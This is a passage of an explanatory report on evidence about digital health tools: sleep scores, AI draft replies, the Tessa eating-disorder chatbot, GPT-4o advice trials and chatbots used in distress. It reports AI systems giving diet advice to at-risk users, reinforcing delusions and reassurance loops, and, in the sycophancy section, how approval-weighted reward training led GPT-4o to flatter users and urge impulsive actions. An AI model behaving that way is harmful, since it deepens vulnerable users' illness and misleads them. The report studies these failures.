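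Users with insomnia scored somewhat higher on a combined scale of negative effects, but the difference is less clear for single questions. For example, 19% of users with insomnia and 14% of the others agreed that the app had increased their worry. The groups differed much more in how many disagreed (41% against 63%), because many users with insomnia gave a neutral answer. When Berge and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and education, insomnia no longer predicted any of the effects, but that analysis grouped neutral answers with disagreement, which may have hidden some of the difference. Only a fifth of the people invited took part, and the survey had no control arm.

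### Experiments with sham scores

*Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia* (Semler and Harvey, 2005) tested the effect of sleep scores by controlling which scores people saw. The researchers gave 22 students and university staff with insomnia a wrist sensor and a small bedside display, which the participants believed received a sleep quality score from the sensor each morning. The display was actually a disguised pager, and the researchers had fixed the scores in advance. Over three mornings, each participant saw a mixture of 1 (poor) and 4 (good). The researchers did not use 5 (excellent) because people in pilot tests hadn't believed it.

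After a poor score, participants had more negative thoughts, felt sleepier, monitored themselves more for signs of bad sleep, and took more precautions such as napping or cancelling plans. These changes closely match the steps in Harvey's loop. Negative thoughts averaged about 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 after a poor score and 3.3 after a good one. The sensor recorded almost the same amount of sleep before both kinds of score, at 7.2 and 7.3 hours.

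*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger experiment with 63 people who had insomnia. When they got up, a watch gave each person a false reading of their sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep. The researchers randomly assigned 32 people to a bad reading and 31 to a good one. By evening, those given a bad reading felt less alert (an effect size of 0.79) and more sleepy and tired (0.55) than those given a good one, but they did about as well on a test of vigilance (0.12).

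Both experiments compared bad scores with good scores, and neither had a group that received no score, so some of the difference may come from good scores helping people. In the larger experiment, mood and alertness rose more during the morning among people given the good score, which fits that explanation. As in the experiment with false heart-rate feedback, the 2005 result applies only to people who believed the feedback, because Semler and Harvey excluded six people who doubted the scores. Both sleep experiments measured the day after the score, so they do not show that a bad score leads to a worse night's sleep, as it would have to if it worsened insomnia.

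*Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022) examined how people slept after receiving false feedback about their sleep. The study asked 54 self-described healthy sleepers to keep a sleep diary. After a week, each person received an email with a made-up score of 92 or 22 out of 100, supposedly calculated from the diary. Among the 46 people with complete data, the two groups did not differ in how much their minds raced at bedtime or in how they slept over the next week.

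These participants were not clearly good sleepers, so the result does not show that bad scores harm people with insomnia but not good sleepers. They averaged 9.3 on a standard sleep questionnaire on which anything above 5 suggests a significant problem, while the people with diagnosed insomnia in Semler and Harvey's experiment averaged 9.6. The different result may have more to do with the feedback, which was a single email rather than a reading from a device on waking. The researchers could not tell how long anyone had looked at the email, and they did not ask about daytime alertness or fatigue, where the other experiments had found their effects. A small pilot like this could also easily miss a modest effect.

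### When the score comes with an explanation

The most encouraging result comes from the Novel Insomnia Treatment Experiment, an Australian trial that gave people with insomnia real data and help interpreting it. Spina, Andrillon and colleagues (2023), in *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, randomly assigned 113 adults to two groups for five weeks. Everyone received a Fitbit wristband, and most also received a headband that recorded brain activity. The feedback group could see their Fitbit data every day. They also had a one-hour session with a trainee psychologist on why trackers and personal impressions disagree, and a weekly report that plotted the two together and explained the gaps. The control group wore the same devices with the sleep data hidden and had a half-hour session of general sleep education.

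Insomnia severity, on a scale from 0 to 28, fell from about 17 in both groups to 11.2 with feedback and 13.3 without it. The difference between the groups was 2.0 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 3.6). At the end, 59% of the feedback group and 78% of the control group still met the criteria for insomnia disorder, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

Feedback was probably good news for many of these people. Before the trial, they believed they slept 39 minutes less per night than the Fitbit recorded and took 20 minutes longer to fall asleep than the headband showed. Participants said the information had eased their worry and that their sleep might not be as bad as they remembered. Nearly the opposite happened in the sham experiments, where a poor score confirmed people's fears.

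But the measurements do not support that explanation well. The gap between what people believed and what the devices recorded shrank by about the same amount in both groups. Anxiety and worry at bedtime were also no lower with feedback. The estimate for anxiety was 1 point higher on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, and the confidence interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 3.5 points higher. The feedback group had a longer session and weekly reports, and they knew which treatment they were getting, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention.

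No group in the trial received scores without guidance, which is the main limitation for anyone selling a tracker. The trial supports a package that includes a session with a trainee psychologist, but it can't show whether the scores contributed to the benefit or did some harm that the guidance outweighed. Spina and colleagues say that wearable data alone might have prolonged anxiety about sleep. They also excluded people who had used a Fitbit in the previous month, which probably left out most of those already preoccupied with their scores. They did not examine who improved and who got worse.

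Some participants in the trial did report that the devices themselves disturbed their sleep. In the final questionnaire, 67 participants reported discomfort with the headband, including disturbed sleep, tenderness and headaches. Nine complained about the Fitbit, some about its light at night.

### What seems to decide the direction

Who receives the feedback probably matters, but the evidence for this is weaker than the theory. No experiment described here gave the same feedback to people with and without insomnia. The best reason for caution with insomnia is that in two experiments, feedback made people with the condition feel worse during the day. The Norwegian survey only weakly suggests the same.

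A poor sleep score can spoil someone's day if it is false, and perhaps also if it is true. Semler and Harvey found that the effect of a score did not depend on whether it matched the sensor's record of the night, although the groups in that comparison were small. Some errors may help. According to Spina and colleagues, the Fitbit tends to overestimate sleep in people with insomnia, so part of the reassurance in their trial may have come from this error. The same error could be harmful if it persuaded someone with an untreated sleep disorder that nothing was wrong. Pham adds that trackers are generally better at detecting sleep than wakefulness and least consistent on the separate stages of sleep, so a low figure for "deep sleep" is poor grounds for worry.

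The case for explaining the data is stronger, because some experiments varied the explanation. Spina and colleagues describe two earlier ones by Nicole Tang and Allison Harvey. In the first, with 40 people, those who learned to read a sensor's record and compare it with their own estimate became less anxious about sleep than those who did not. In the second, with 48 people, working through their own data, which a score alone doesn't let users do, helped more than being told that estimates and records can differ.

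Professional advice is consistent with this. *Novel psychotherapies for insomnia*, a review of treatments, recommends that therapists keep using sleep diaries, because insomnia is a problem of how people experience their sleep. It suggests using trackers to record when patients go to bed and get up. The National Sleep Foundation's *Sleep Health and Consumer Technologies* (2025) supports consumer sleep technology, which the foundation runs programmes to promote, but warns users against relying too much on the data. Pham suggests that some patients look at their scores less often, or not at all for a while. This is sensible to try, although it is a clinician's opinion and not a trial result.

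### Aids that interrupt, and silence that worries

Each prompt from an app meant to help people concentrate takes some attention away from their task. Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert (2015), in *The attentional cost of receiving a cell phone notification*, found that people made more errors on a demanding task when their phone received a notification, even if they did not look at it. Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016), in *"Silence Your Phones"*, asked 221 students to spend one week with phone alerts on and another with them off. The students reported more inattention and restlessness in the week with alerts on.

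Turning off all notifications also has drawbacks. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-week field experiment in which an app controlled when 237 people received notifications. Participants received them as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all. Those with three batches a day felt more attentive and productive, less stressed and more in control of their phones than those who received notifications as usual. Those who received none gained few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and more fear of missing out. These findings are based on self-reports from people who knew how their notifications were being delivered, so expectations may have influenced their answers.

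The result makes sense if people check their phones partly to find out whether they have missed something. They can find out from a predictable batch of notifications, but if the phone is silent they have to look. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Sound of silence*, found that people who kept their phones silent checked them more often than people who used vibration, especially if they were prone to fear of missing out. The participants had chosen their own settings, so heavy checkers may simply have preferred silence. An AI filter that holds back messages it rates as unimportant could create the same worry, because users can only find out what it held back by looking.

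The best-known software trial for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) tested a video game that adjusts its difficulty to the player. *A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD* (Kollins et al., 2020) compared it with a word game in 348 children. Children who played the adaptive game improved more on a computer test of attention, but their parents did not report a greater improvement in symptoms. Of the 180 children who used the adaptive game, five became frustrated and three had headaches, but these side effects don't indicate whether any child became more distractible.

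### AI that drafts replies for overloaded staff

Doctors in the United States receive many messages from patients, and some hospitals now use AI to draft the replies. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) compared doctors in San Diego who had the drafts with colleagues who did not. Doctors with drafts spent 21.8% more time reading, wrote replies that were 17.9% longer, and saved no time on replying. The researchers did not assign the doctors at random, but they did measure an increase in one part of the workload that the tool was meant to reduce.

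*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024) describes a pilot at Stanford that also found no saving in time, but clinicians' ratings of their task load and work exhaustion fell. They used about 20% of the drafts on average. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than starting from nothing. But the study compared the same people's ratings before and after, without a control group, so enthusiasm for a new tool could also explain the change.

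A simple calculation shows why a low rate of use matters. Suppose that reading a draft takes 10 seconds and that using one saves 40 seconds of writing. If clinicians read every draft and use 20% of them, the average saving per message is:

(0.20 × 40) − 10 = −2 seconds

The tool then adds 2 seconds to each message. It breaks even when clinicians use 10 / 40 = 25% of the drafts, and at 50% it saves 10 seconds per message. Both studies tested early versions of these tools, and better drafts should raise the share that clinicians use. Clinicians may also read better drafts less carefully, which would save time but let more errors reach patients.

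Tools that write up notes from a recorded consultation have done better in a randomised trial. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors to one of two such products or to their usual methods. One product cut the time spent on notes by about 9.5% compared with the control group, while the other made no significant difference. Doctors also reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies, so someone still has to check the notes. Whether such a tool relieves overload depends partly on that checking time and on any extra patients or messages that managers add once the notes take less time.

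## Checking whether coaching and advice help or harm

A coaching tool advises people on things like how much to eat, when to exercise or how to handle a difficult colleague. Even factually correct advice can cause harm, because what suits most people may be bad for the people the tool is meant to help. The best-documented example is Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders that gave users tips on losing weight.

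### How sound advice feeds a condition

Calorie targets are the clearest case. A daily limit may help an adult who needs to lose weight for health reasons. Someone with anorexia, though, restricts food out of fear of gaining weight. Feeling full seems to them like a sign of weight gain, so they eat less, which maintains the disorder. A target gives them a number to beat, and the relief of staying under it makes further restriction more likely. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with eating disorders can experience restriction as progress towards a personal goal rather than as a symptom. They may therefore ask a chatbot for help restricting and rate its answer highly.

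Tips on avoiding stress can have a similar effect on someone with anxiety. An overworked manager may benefit from skipping a few meetings. Someone who is afraid of speaking in front of colleagues will also feel better after skipping one, but they won't learn that it would have gone tolerably, and the next meeting will seem more frightening. Napping and cancelling plans can prolong insomnia in much the same way.

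Keeping a daily log is a plausible third example, since a perfectionist may treat every entry as a test, but the evidence is weaker. The systematic review *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* includes a study by Berry and colleagues in which people who tracked more at one point in the day restricted their eating more at the next. The effect did not carry over to other days, and it was no stronger in perfectionists. Surveys in the same review have mixed results on whether people who use calorie-tracking apps have more disordered eating.

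### What the original Tessa did

Tessa began as a cheaper way to deliver Student Bodies, an online programme that used cognitive behavioural therapy to reduce women's concerns about weight and shape. MDedge reports that Student Bodies needed trained moderators, who spent more than 45 minutes with participants. Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and elsewhere worked with the company X2AI, which later became Cass, to turn the programme into a chatbot. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, helped fund the work.

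*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa, a chatbot that led users through an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order, with replies the researchers had written in advance. The programme was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder, and the researchers screened out anyone who seemed to have one already.

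Even scripted replies sometimes went wrong. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their body, one answered that it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that the user could recognise a moment of confidence. Seven team members found such problems by reading transcripts, which took them no more than 60 hours over six months. They replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording and used software to choose a suitable reply based on the tone of each message. In the last 26,305 lines of user comments, they found only minor errors.

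The randomised trial *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) compared the chatbot Tessa with a waiting list in 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Concern about weight and shape fell more with Tessa, with effect sizes of 0.20 at three months and 0.19 at six. Overall eating disorder symptoms also fell more at three months (0.29), but not at six. The odds of staying free of an eating disorder at six months were about twice as high with Tessa (odds ratio 2.13, confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Depression, anxiety and belief in a thin ideal did not differ between the groups.

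These benefits are modest, but they are evidence that the scripted programme helped the women it was meant for. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on NEDA's research council, told MDedge that comparing Tessa with a waiting list made it hard to know how it measured up against other kinds of help.

### What changed, and how people found out

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers to users' questions. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed.

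The first known warning came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who runs an eating disorders association in Massachusetts. She had screenshots in which Tessa encouraged her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. NEDA passed them on, and the wording was soon gone. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, says NEDA reported another unsuitable answer in early 2023, this time from the generative feature. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she does not know which incident he means.

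In May 2023, news broke that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting the chatbot Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried it. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and its suggestions included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa told her that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) cites screenshots, seen by the newspaper, in which Tessa also advised her to count calories and weigh herself every day. The psychologist Alexis Conason tried Tessa and got the same weekly weight-loss goal.

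Doctors told the newspaper that this advice is generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but not for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. Maxwell said that everything Tessa suggested had contributed to her own eating disorder (Fortune, 2023). She posted about the conversation on social media and sent NEDA her screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving them.

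### Who blamed what

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead Tessa's development, said in WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) that her team had not written the weight-loss advice and that she did not know how it got into the chatbot. Rauws did not initially say whether Tessa had generative features, but then confirmed in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that Cass had added them in 2022. He said Cass's contract with NEDA allowed this. Thompson said NEDA had neither known about nor authorised the change.

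The generative feature is the most likely source of the calorie advice, since the original program could not compose new answers. The source of the snack advice is less clear. Rauws says it was part of Tessa's prewritten text, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Both could be right, because some of Tessa's functions, including the one that responded to questions, came from the company's wider chatbot platform, according to Chan and colleagues.

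Nobody knows how much harm Tessa did. Cass found unhealthy content in about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over the holiday weekend when Maxwell's test became public. That is 0.1%, but the total includes users' messages as well as Tessa's, on every subject. If only 250 of Tessa's replies had been about weight, the same 25 would be 10% of them. Many of the people using Tessa that weekend were testing it rather than seeking help. Thompson said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before then without complaint, but Ostroff's screenshots seem to contradict this. People who welcome diet advice are also unlikely to complain about it.

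Evidence for one version of a tool does not carry over to an altered one. In early 2023, NEDA could cite a randomised trial of a chatbot that was also called Tessa and came from the same company. But the trial had tested prewritten replies, and some users were now reading answers that no researcher had seen. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) warns that results for a scripted chatbot may not apply to an AI chatbot, and that results for an AI chatbot may not hold after a software upgrade. It adds that even the original Tessa was not purely scripted, because it used AI to judge the tone of users' messages.

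### Personal advice from GPT-4o

Tessa's users may not have acted on what they read, but a large trial suggests that people often do follow a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the trial, which recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. Participants talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models. The researchers randomly assigned about eight in nine to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss a hobby or interest.

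Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of them said they had followed its advice. Among people who discussed a problem, giving the model personal details about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice, so developers can't count on users to be more careful when the stakes are higher.

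Wellbeing was slightly lower immediately after a conversation about a problem than after one about a hobby, by 0.09 (interval 0.03 to 0.15) on a combined score from ten questionnaires. Harmful advice may not be the reason, since chatting about a hobby is often more pleasant than thinking about a problem. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 and could easily have been zero, and wellbeing had returned to roughly where it began.

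The researchers also looked for individuals who got worse. Around 6% to 8% of participants in each group deteriorated on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between groups. This is reassuring, but the hobby group had only about 250 people, so the trial could have missed an increase of two or three cases per 100. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether talking to GPT-4o about any topic affects these rates.

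In the trial, a second model checked every GPT-4o reply and replaced any that it judged potentially harmful, so the trial did not test GPT-4o as the public used it. Without this filter, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have received at least one such reply. The filter was trained on ratings from experts, who often disagreed about which advice was harmful. The study also tested one conversation per participant in the general population, so it provides little evidence about people with eating disorders or about long exchanges during a delusion or suicidal crisis.

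### A coaching app that seemed to help

Repeated coaching had better results in a trial of Flourish, an app in which an AI coach talks with users about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app at least twice a week or to join a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive emotion than those on the waiting list (an effect size of 0.33). Their loneliness had fallen faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience had grown. Mindfulness held steady in the app group but declined in the waiting-list group.

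The Flourish app made no significant difference to depression, anxiety, stress or negative emotion, and most of the gains on other measures were small and only just statistically significant. A college could reasonably consider it for improving students' general wellbeing, but this trial gives no reason to buy it as a treatment for anxiety. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third owns shares in it, although researchers without a financial interest led the data collection.

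Different comparison groups may explain part of the contrast with the GPT-4o trial. Students on the waiting list got nothing new, so the measured benefit of Flourish includes any effect of receiving attention or expecting to improve. In the GPT-4o trial, both groups had a friendly conversation with a chatbot, which cancels out most of that effect. But Flourish also had six weeks to work and encouraged students to spend time with other people, so its advantage may be real.

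### When harm looks like success

The usual measures of success for diet and fitness coaches can hide harm. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, describes a year-long trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues that compared an AI-led diabetes prevention programme with one led by human coaches. About 12.5% of each group lost at least 4% of their weight and exercised for at least 150 minutes a week. More people completed the AI programme (64% against 50%). These results are useful for people at risk of diabetes, but someone who met the goals by skipping meals and exercising compulsively would count as a success on both measures, and might well be among the most engaged users.

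A trial can detect such harm only if researchers ask participants about it. *The effectiveness and safety of a mobile application-based self-regulation intervention* studied a weight-loss app that does not rely on AI. The app prompted adults with obesity to weigh themselves daily, and the outcomes included symptoms of disordered eating. Only 39% of the 1,607 participants reported their weight after six months. If the people who fare worst are the most likely to stop answering, a trial can underestimate harm even when researchers ask the right questions.

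Generative AI is not necessarily unsafe for people with eating disorders. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*, another review, describes a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that specialists refined for mental health treatment over years of combined work. Eating disorder symptoms fell more over four weeks among people who used it than among those on a waiting list, and the difference remained at the eight-week follow-up. But a comparison with a waiting list can't show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's advice.

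### Checks a buyer can make

A buyer should find out whom the trial excluded and whether those people will use the product. Tessa's developers screened out women who already had an eating disorder from the trial, but such people are bound to visit an eating disorder charity's website. It is unclear whether NEDA meant to offer them Tessa. Before the launch, Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that NEDA would offer it both to people who screened positive for an eating disorder and to those at risk. The Wall Street Journal later reported that it was only for those at risk.

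Screening would still have missed some people with eating disorders. Chan and colleagues report that their questionnaire identifies 90% of people with anorexia but only 55% of those with purging disorder, who vomit or misuse laxatives without bingeing. If vulnerable people will use a tool, it is better to include them in a trial with suitable safeguards. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) did this with a scripted chatbot for people awaiting treatment for an eating disorder.

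The buyer should also ask whether the tested version is the one on sale. The vendor should be able to state which model, instructions, filters and features the trial used, and what has changed since. For example, the GPT-4o trial only weakly supports a coaching app that uses the same model without the trial's filter. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of any change that affects the tool's answers and let the buyer test it first. NEDA and Cass were still arguing after the event about whether their contract had allowed the upgrade.

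Finally, the buyer should check whether the tool can detect when its standard advice is wrong for the person asking. Wang and colleagues tested this with 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum. Many contained hints that an informed reader would notice, such as "UGW" (ultimate goal weight). The researchers gave the questions to three openly available models, with and without a short profile of the user, and had another model score the safety of the answers out of 100. High-risk answers were about twice as common without a profile. The models often missed the hints in the questions, but their safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points when the profile mentioned an eating disorder.

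Answers to profiles with a high body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) scored 15 to 25 points lower than answers to profiles with a low BMI. Some extra caution makes sense for thin users, because further weight loss is more dangerous for them. But people of any size can have an eating disorder, and the questions were otherwise the same. The scores are probably somewhat too generous overall, because when a clinician rated a sample of the answers, the scoring model had underestimated the risk in 18% of cases and overestimated it in 7%.

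A disclaimer does not make unsafe advice safe. Rauws said that Tessa's weight-loss advice came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) found that some replies opened with a similar warning and then gave unsafe diet advice. The study tested three small models from 2024, so current products may do better. In the clinician-rated sample, 71% of each model's answers were unsafe when a user asked for a very restrictive diet without mentioning an eating disorder. The clinician rated every outright refusal as safe, but a coach that refuses all questions about food would be useless to most people.

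A buyer can run a small version of these tests before signing a contract. They could choose 20 questions that users are likely to ask and give each to the tool in three forms: alone, with a subtle sign of the condition, and with the condition stated openly. A clinician who treats the condition should then read the answers without knowing which form produced them. If the advice is useful for the plain question but stays the same when the subtle sign is added, the tool will probably give its standard advice to the people it is most likely to harm.

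## Supporting people in distress by chatbot

People who tell a chatbot that they are frightened or hopeless often want comfort more than advice. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy in Germany, cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people in various British, German and American samples use chatbots for their mental health.

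A comforting reply usually includes validation, which means telling a user that their feelings or beliefs are understandable or correct. Validating a feeling can sound almost the same as validating a belief. "It makes sense that you're scared" validates the fear, while "you're right to be scared" also validates the reason for it. In several conditions, believing that reason helps keep the person ill.

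### Reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive, frightening thoughts and feel driven to do something that relieves the fear, such as washing, checking or asking for reassurance.

A man with OCD might drive over a bump on his way home and fear that he has hit a cyclist. He asks a chatbot whether he would have noticed. "Almost certainly," it replies. "A collision is loud, and you would have felt the impact." He relaxes for ten minutes. Then he remembers that the radio was on, and asks whether music could have covered the sound. The chatbot answers that this is very unlikely, and that his car would probably show some damage. He feels better again and goes outside to look, but he finds a scratch he can't remember seeing before and wants to know how to tell an old scratch from a new one.

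Each reply is kind and reasonable, but the man is no closer to letting the matter go. Asking brings him relief, so he will probably ask sooner next time. The answers also give him new details to doubt, first the noise and then the damage. Because he always asks, he never finds out that the fear would have faded without an answer. In the standard psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, a therapist addresses this last problem by helping the person face the frightening thought without doing what relieves the fear.

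Friends and relatives give reassurance too, but they get tired and eventually notice that they have answered the same question five times. A chatbot is available all night and will usually answer as patiently the fifth time as the first. If the user starts a new conversation, it may have no record of the earlier ones.

Health anxiety works similarly but is harder to design for, because the symptom is real and occasionally serious. Someone who asks once about a headache needs a useful answer, including when to see a doctor. By the tenth question about the same headache, they learn nothing new from another list of harmless causes, and a list that includes brain tumours for completeness makes them anxious enough to ask again. A developer who reviews the replies one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

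### Agreement in delusion and mania

A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. It may start as a suspicion. For example, someone sees the same car outside their home twice and asks a chatbot whether somebody could be watching them. The chatbot tells them to trust their instincts and suggests keeping a record of number plates. They then watch the street for hours, recognise more cars, and report these to the chatbot too. The chatbot can reinforce the belief without stating that it is true, by treating it as a reasonable starting point for the next reply.

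*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, describes a theory by Augustin and colleagues in which a chatbot helps to build a user's delusion as well as failing to correct it. They call this process an "amplification spiral" and point to three features of chatbots that may combine to produce it: the replies match the user's way of speaking, draw on personal details the user has given, and tend to agree with the user.

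Mania is a period of unusually high mood and energy in which people sleep little and may make reckless plans. If someone with mania believes at four in the morning that they have made a great discovery, a chatbot may praise the idea and help draft the announcement, while a friend would probably be asleep or worried. The conversation also keeps the person awake, and lost sleep can make mania worse.

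Psychiatrists have begun to publish individual cases. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline, but not as the main cause of the illness.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had delusions of grandeur and hallucinated the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents took her to a London hospital. They had found thousands of messages with a chatbot on her phone, going back three months. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her symptoms closely resembled those replies. But she also had a fever, a fast pulse, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, so a physical illness may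 have played a part, and her doctors arranged extensive tests.

### Hopelessness and suicidal crisis

A person with depression tends to interpret a setback as proof that nothing will improve. They withdraw from other people and from things they used to enjoy, and so have fewer experiences that might prove them wrong. A reply such as "it makes sense that you can't see a way forward" may be comforting at first. If the chatbot offers nothing else, the user and chatbot can together build a case for giving up, as happened in the simulated conversations that Chandra and colleagues studied. Therapists validate feelings too, but they then usually suggest another way of seeing the situation or something small to try.

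In a suicidal crisis, the most important thing is often to get another person involved. But people who feel ashamed, or believe they are a burden, hide how bad things are. Nobody offers help because nobody knows, and to the person in crisis the silence looks like proof that nobody cares, so they keep hiding it. A chatbot strengthens this loop most when it discourages outside help, for instance by agreeing that the user's family would not understand, or by presenting itself as the only one who does. It can also displace help without discouraging it, because a user who has confided in it for three hours may no longer feel the need to phone anyone.

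*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article by psychiatrists and other researchers, describes a minority of chatbot users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first, even when the chatbot has written nothing overtly unsafe.

### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chatbots tend to agree with or flatter their users, partly because of how companies train them. This tendency is called sycophancy, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that "single-mindedly" pursue human approval.

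OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the part of training where this can happen. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals can cover whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The developers decide how much weight each signal gets.

A simplified example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only two signals, quality and user approval, and that w is the weight on approval:

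score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

When a user describes a paranoid suspicion, a candid reply might score 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while an agreeable reply might score 0.6 and 0.9. If the training reward is a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.2 on approval, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. With a weight of 0.5, the agreeable reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The order switches when the weight on approval passes one third, so developers who slightly increase that weight can unintentionally reverse the behaviour that training rewards.

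Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

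OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other people's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

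The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback can mislead. The man with the scratched car would probably have given every reply a thumbs-up, and his repeated visits would have counted as healthy usage.

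The episode shows that a company can accidentally make a model more sycophantic and miss it in testing. Neither of OpenAI's statements about the update gives data on users' mental health, so we can't tell from the episode how many people were harmed. The withdrawn version was in use for less than a week, so it can't explain harm that developed over months. Its replacement was less sycophantic, but not necessarily free of the problem. OpenAI said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

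### What Danish psychiatric records show

Until 2026, most evidence of harm came from news reports and online forums. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard at Aarhus University looked for it in medical records instead. They searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in central Denmark between September 2022 and June 2025 (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, then settled any disagreements.

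They judged that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression and anxiety each affected fewer than five. Some patients had used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessions, as in the invented example above, but the numbers are too small to show how common this is.

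In the same records, the researchers found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks.

The 38 cases cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Dividing them by all 54,000 patients gives 0.07%, which is probably too low. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could find only patients whose use happened to come up and was written down. Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. The rate among the 126 users, 30%, is probably too high, because clinicians have more reason to record a chatbot that seems to be causing trouble than one that helps with everyday tasks.

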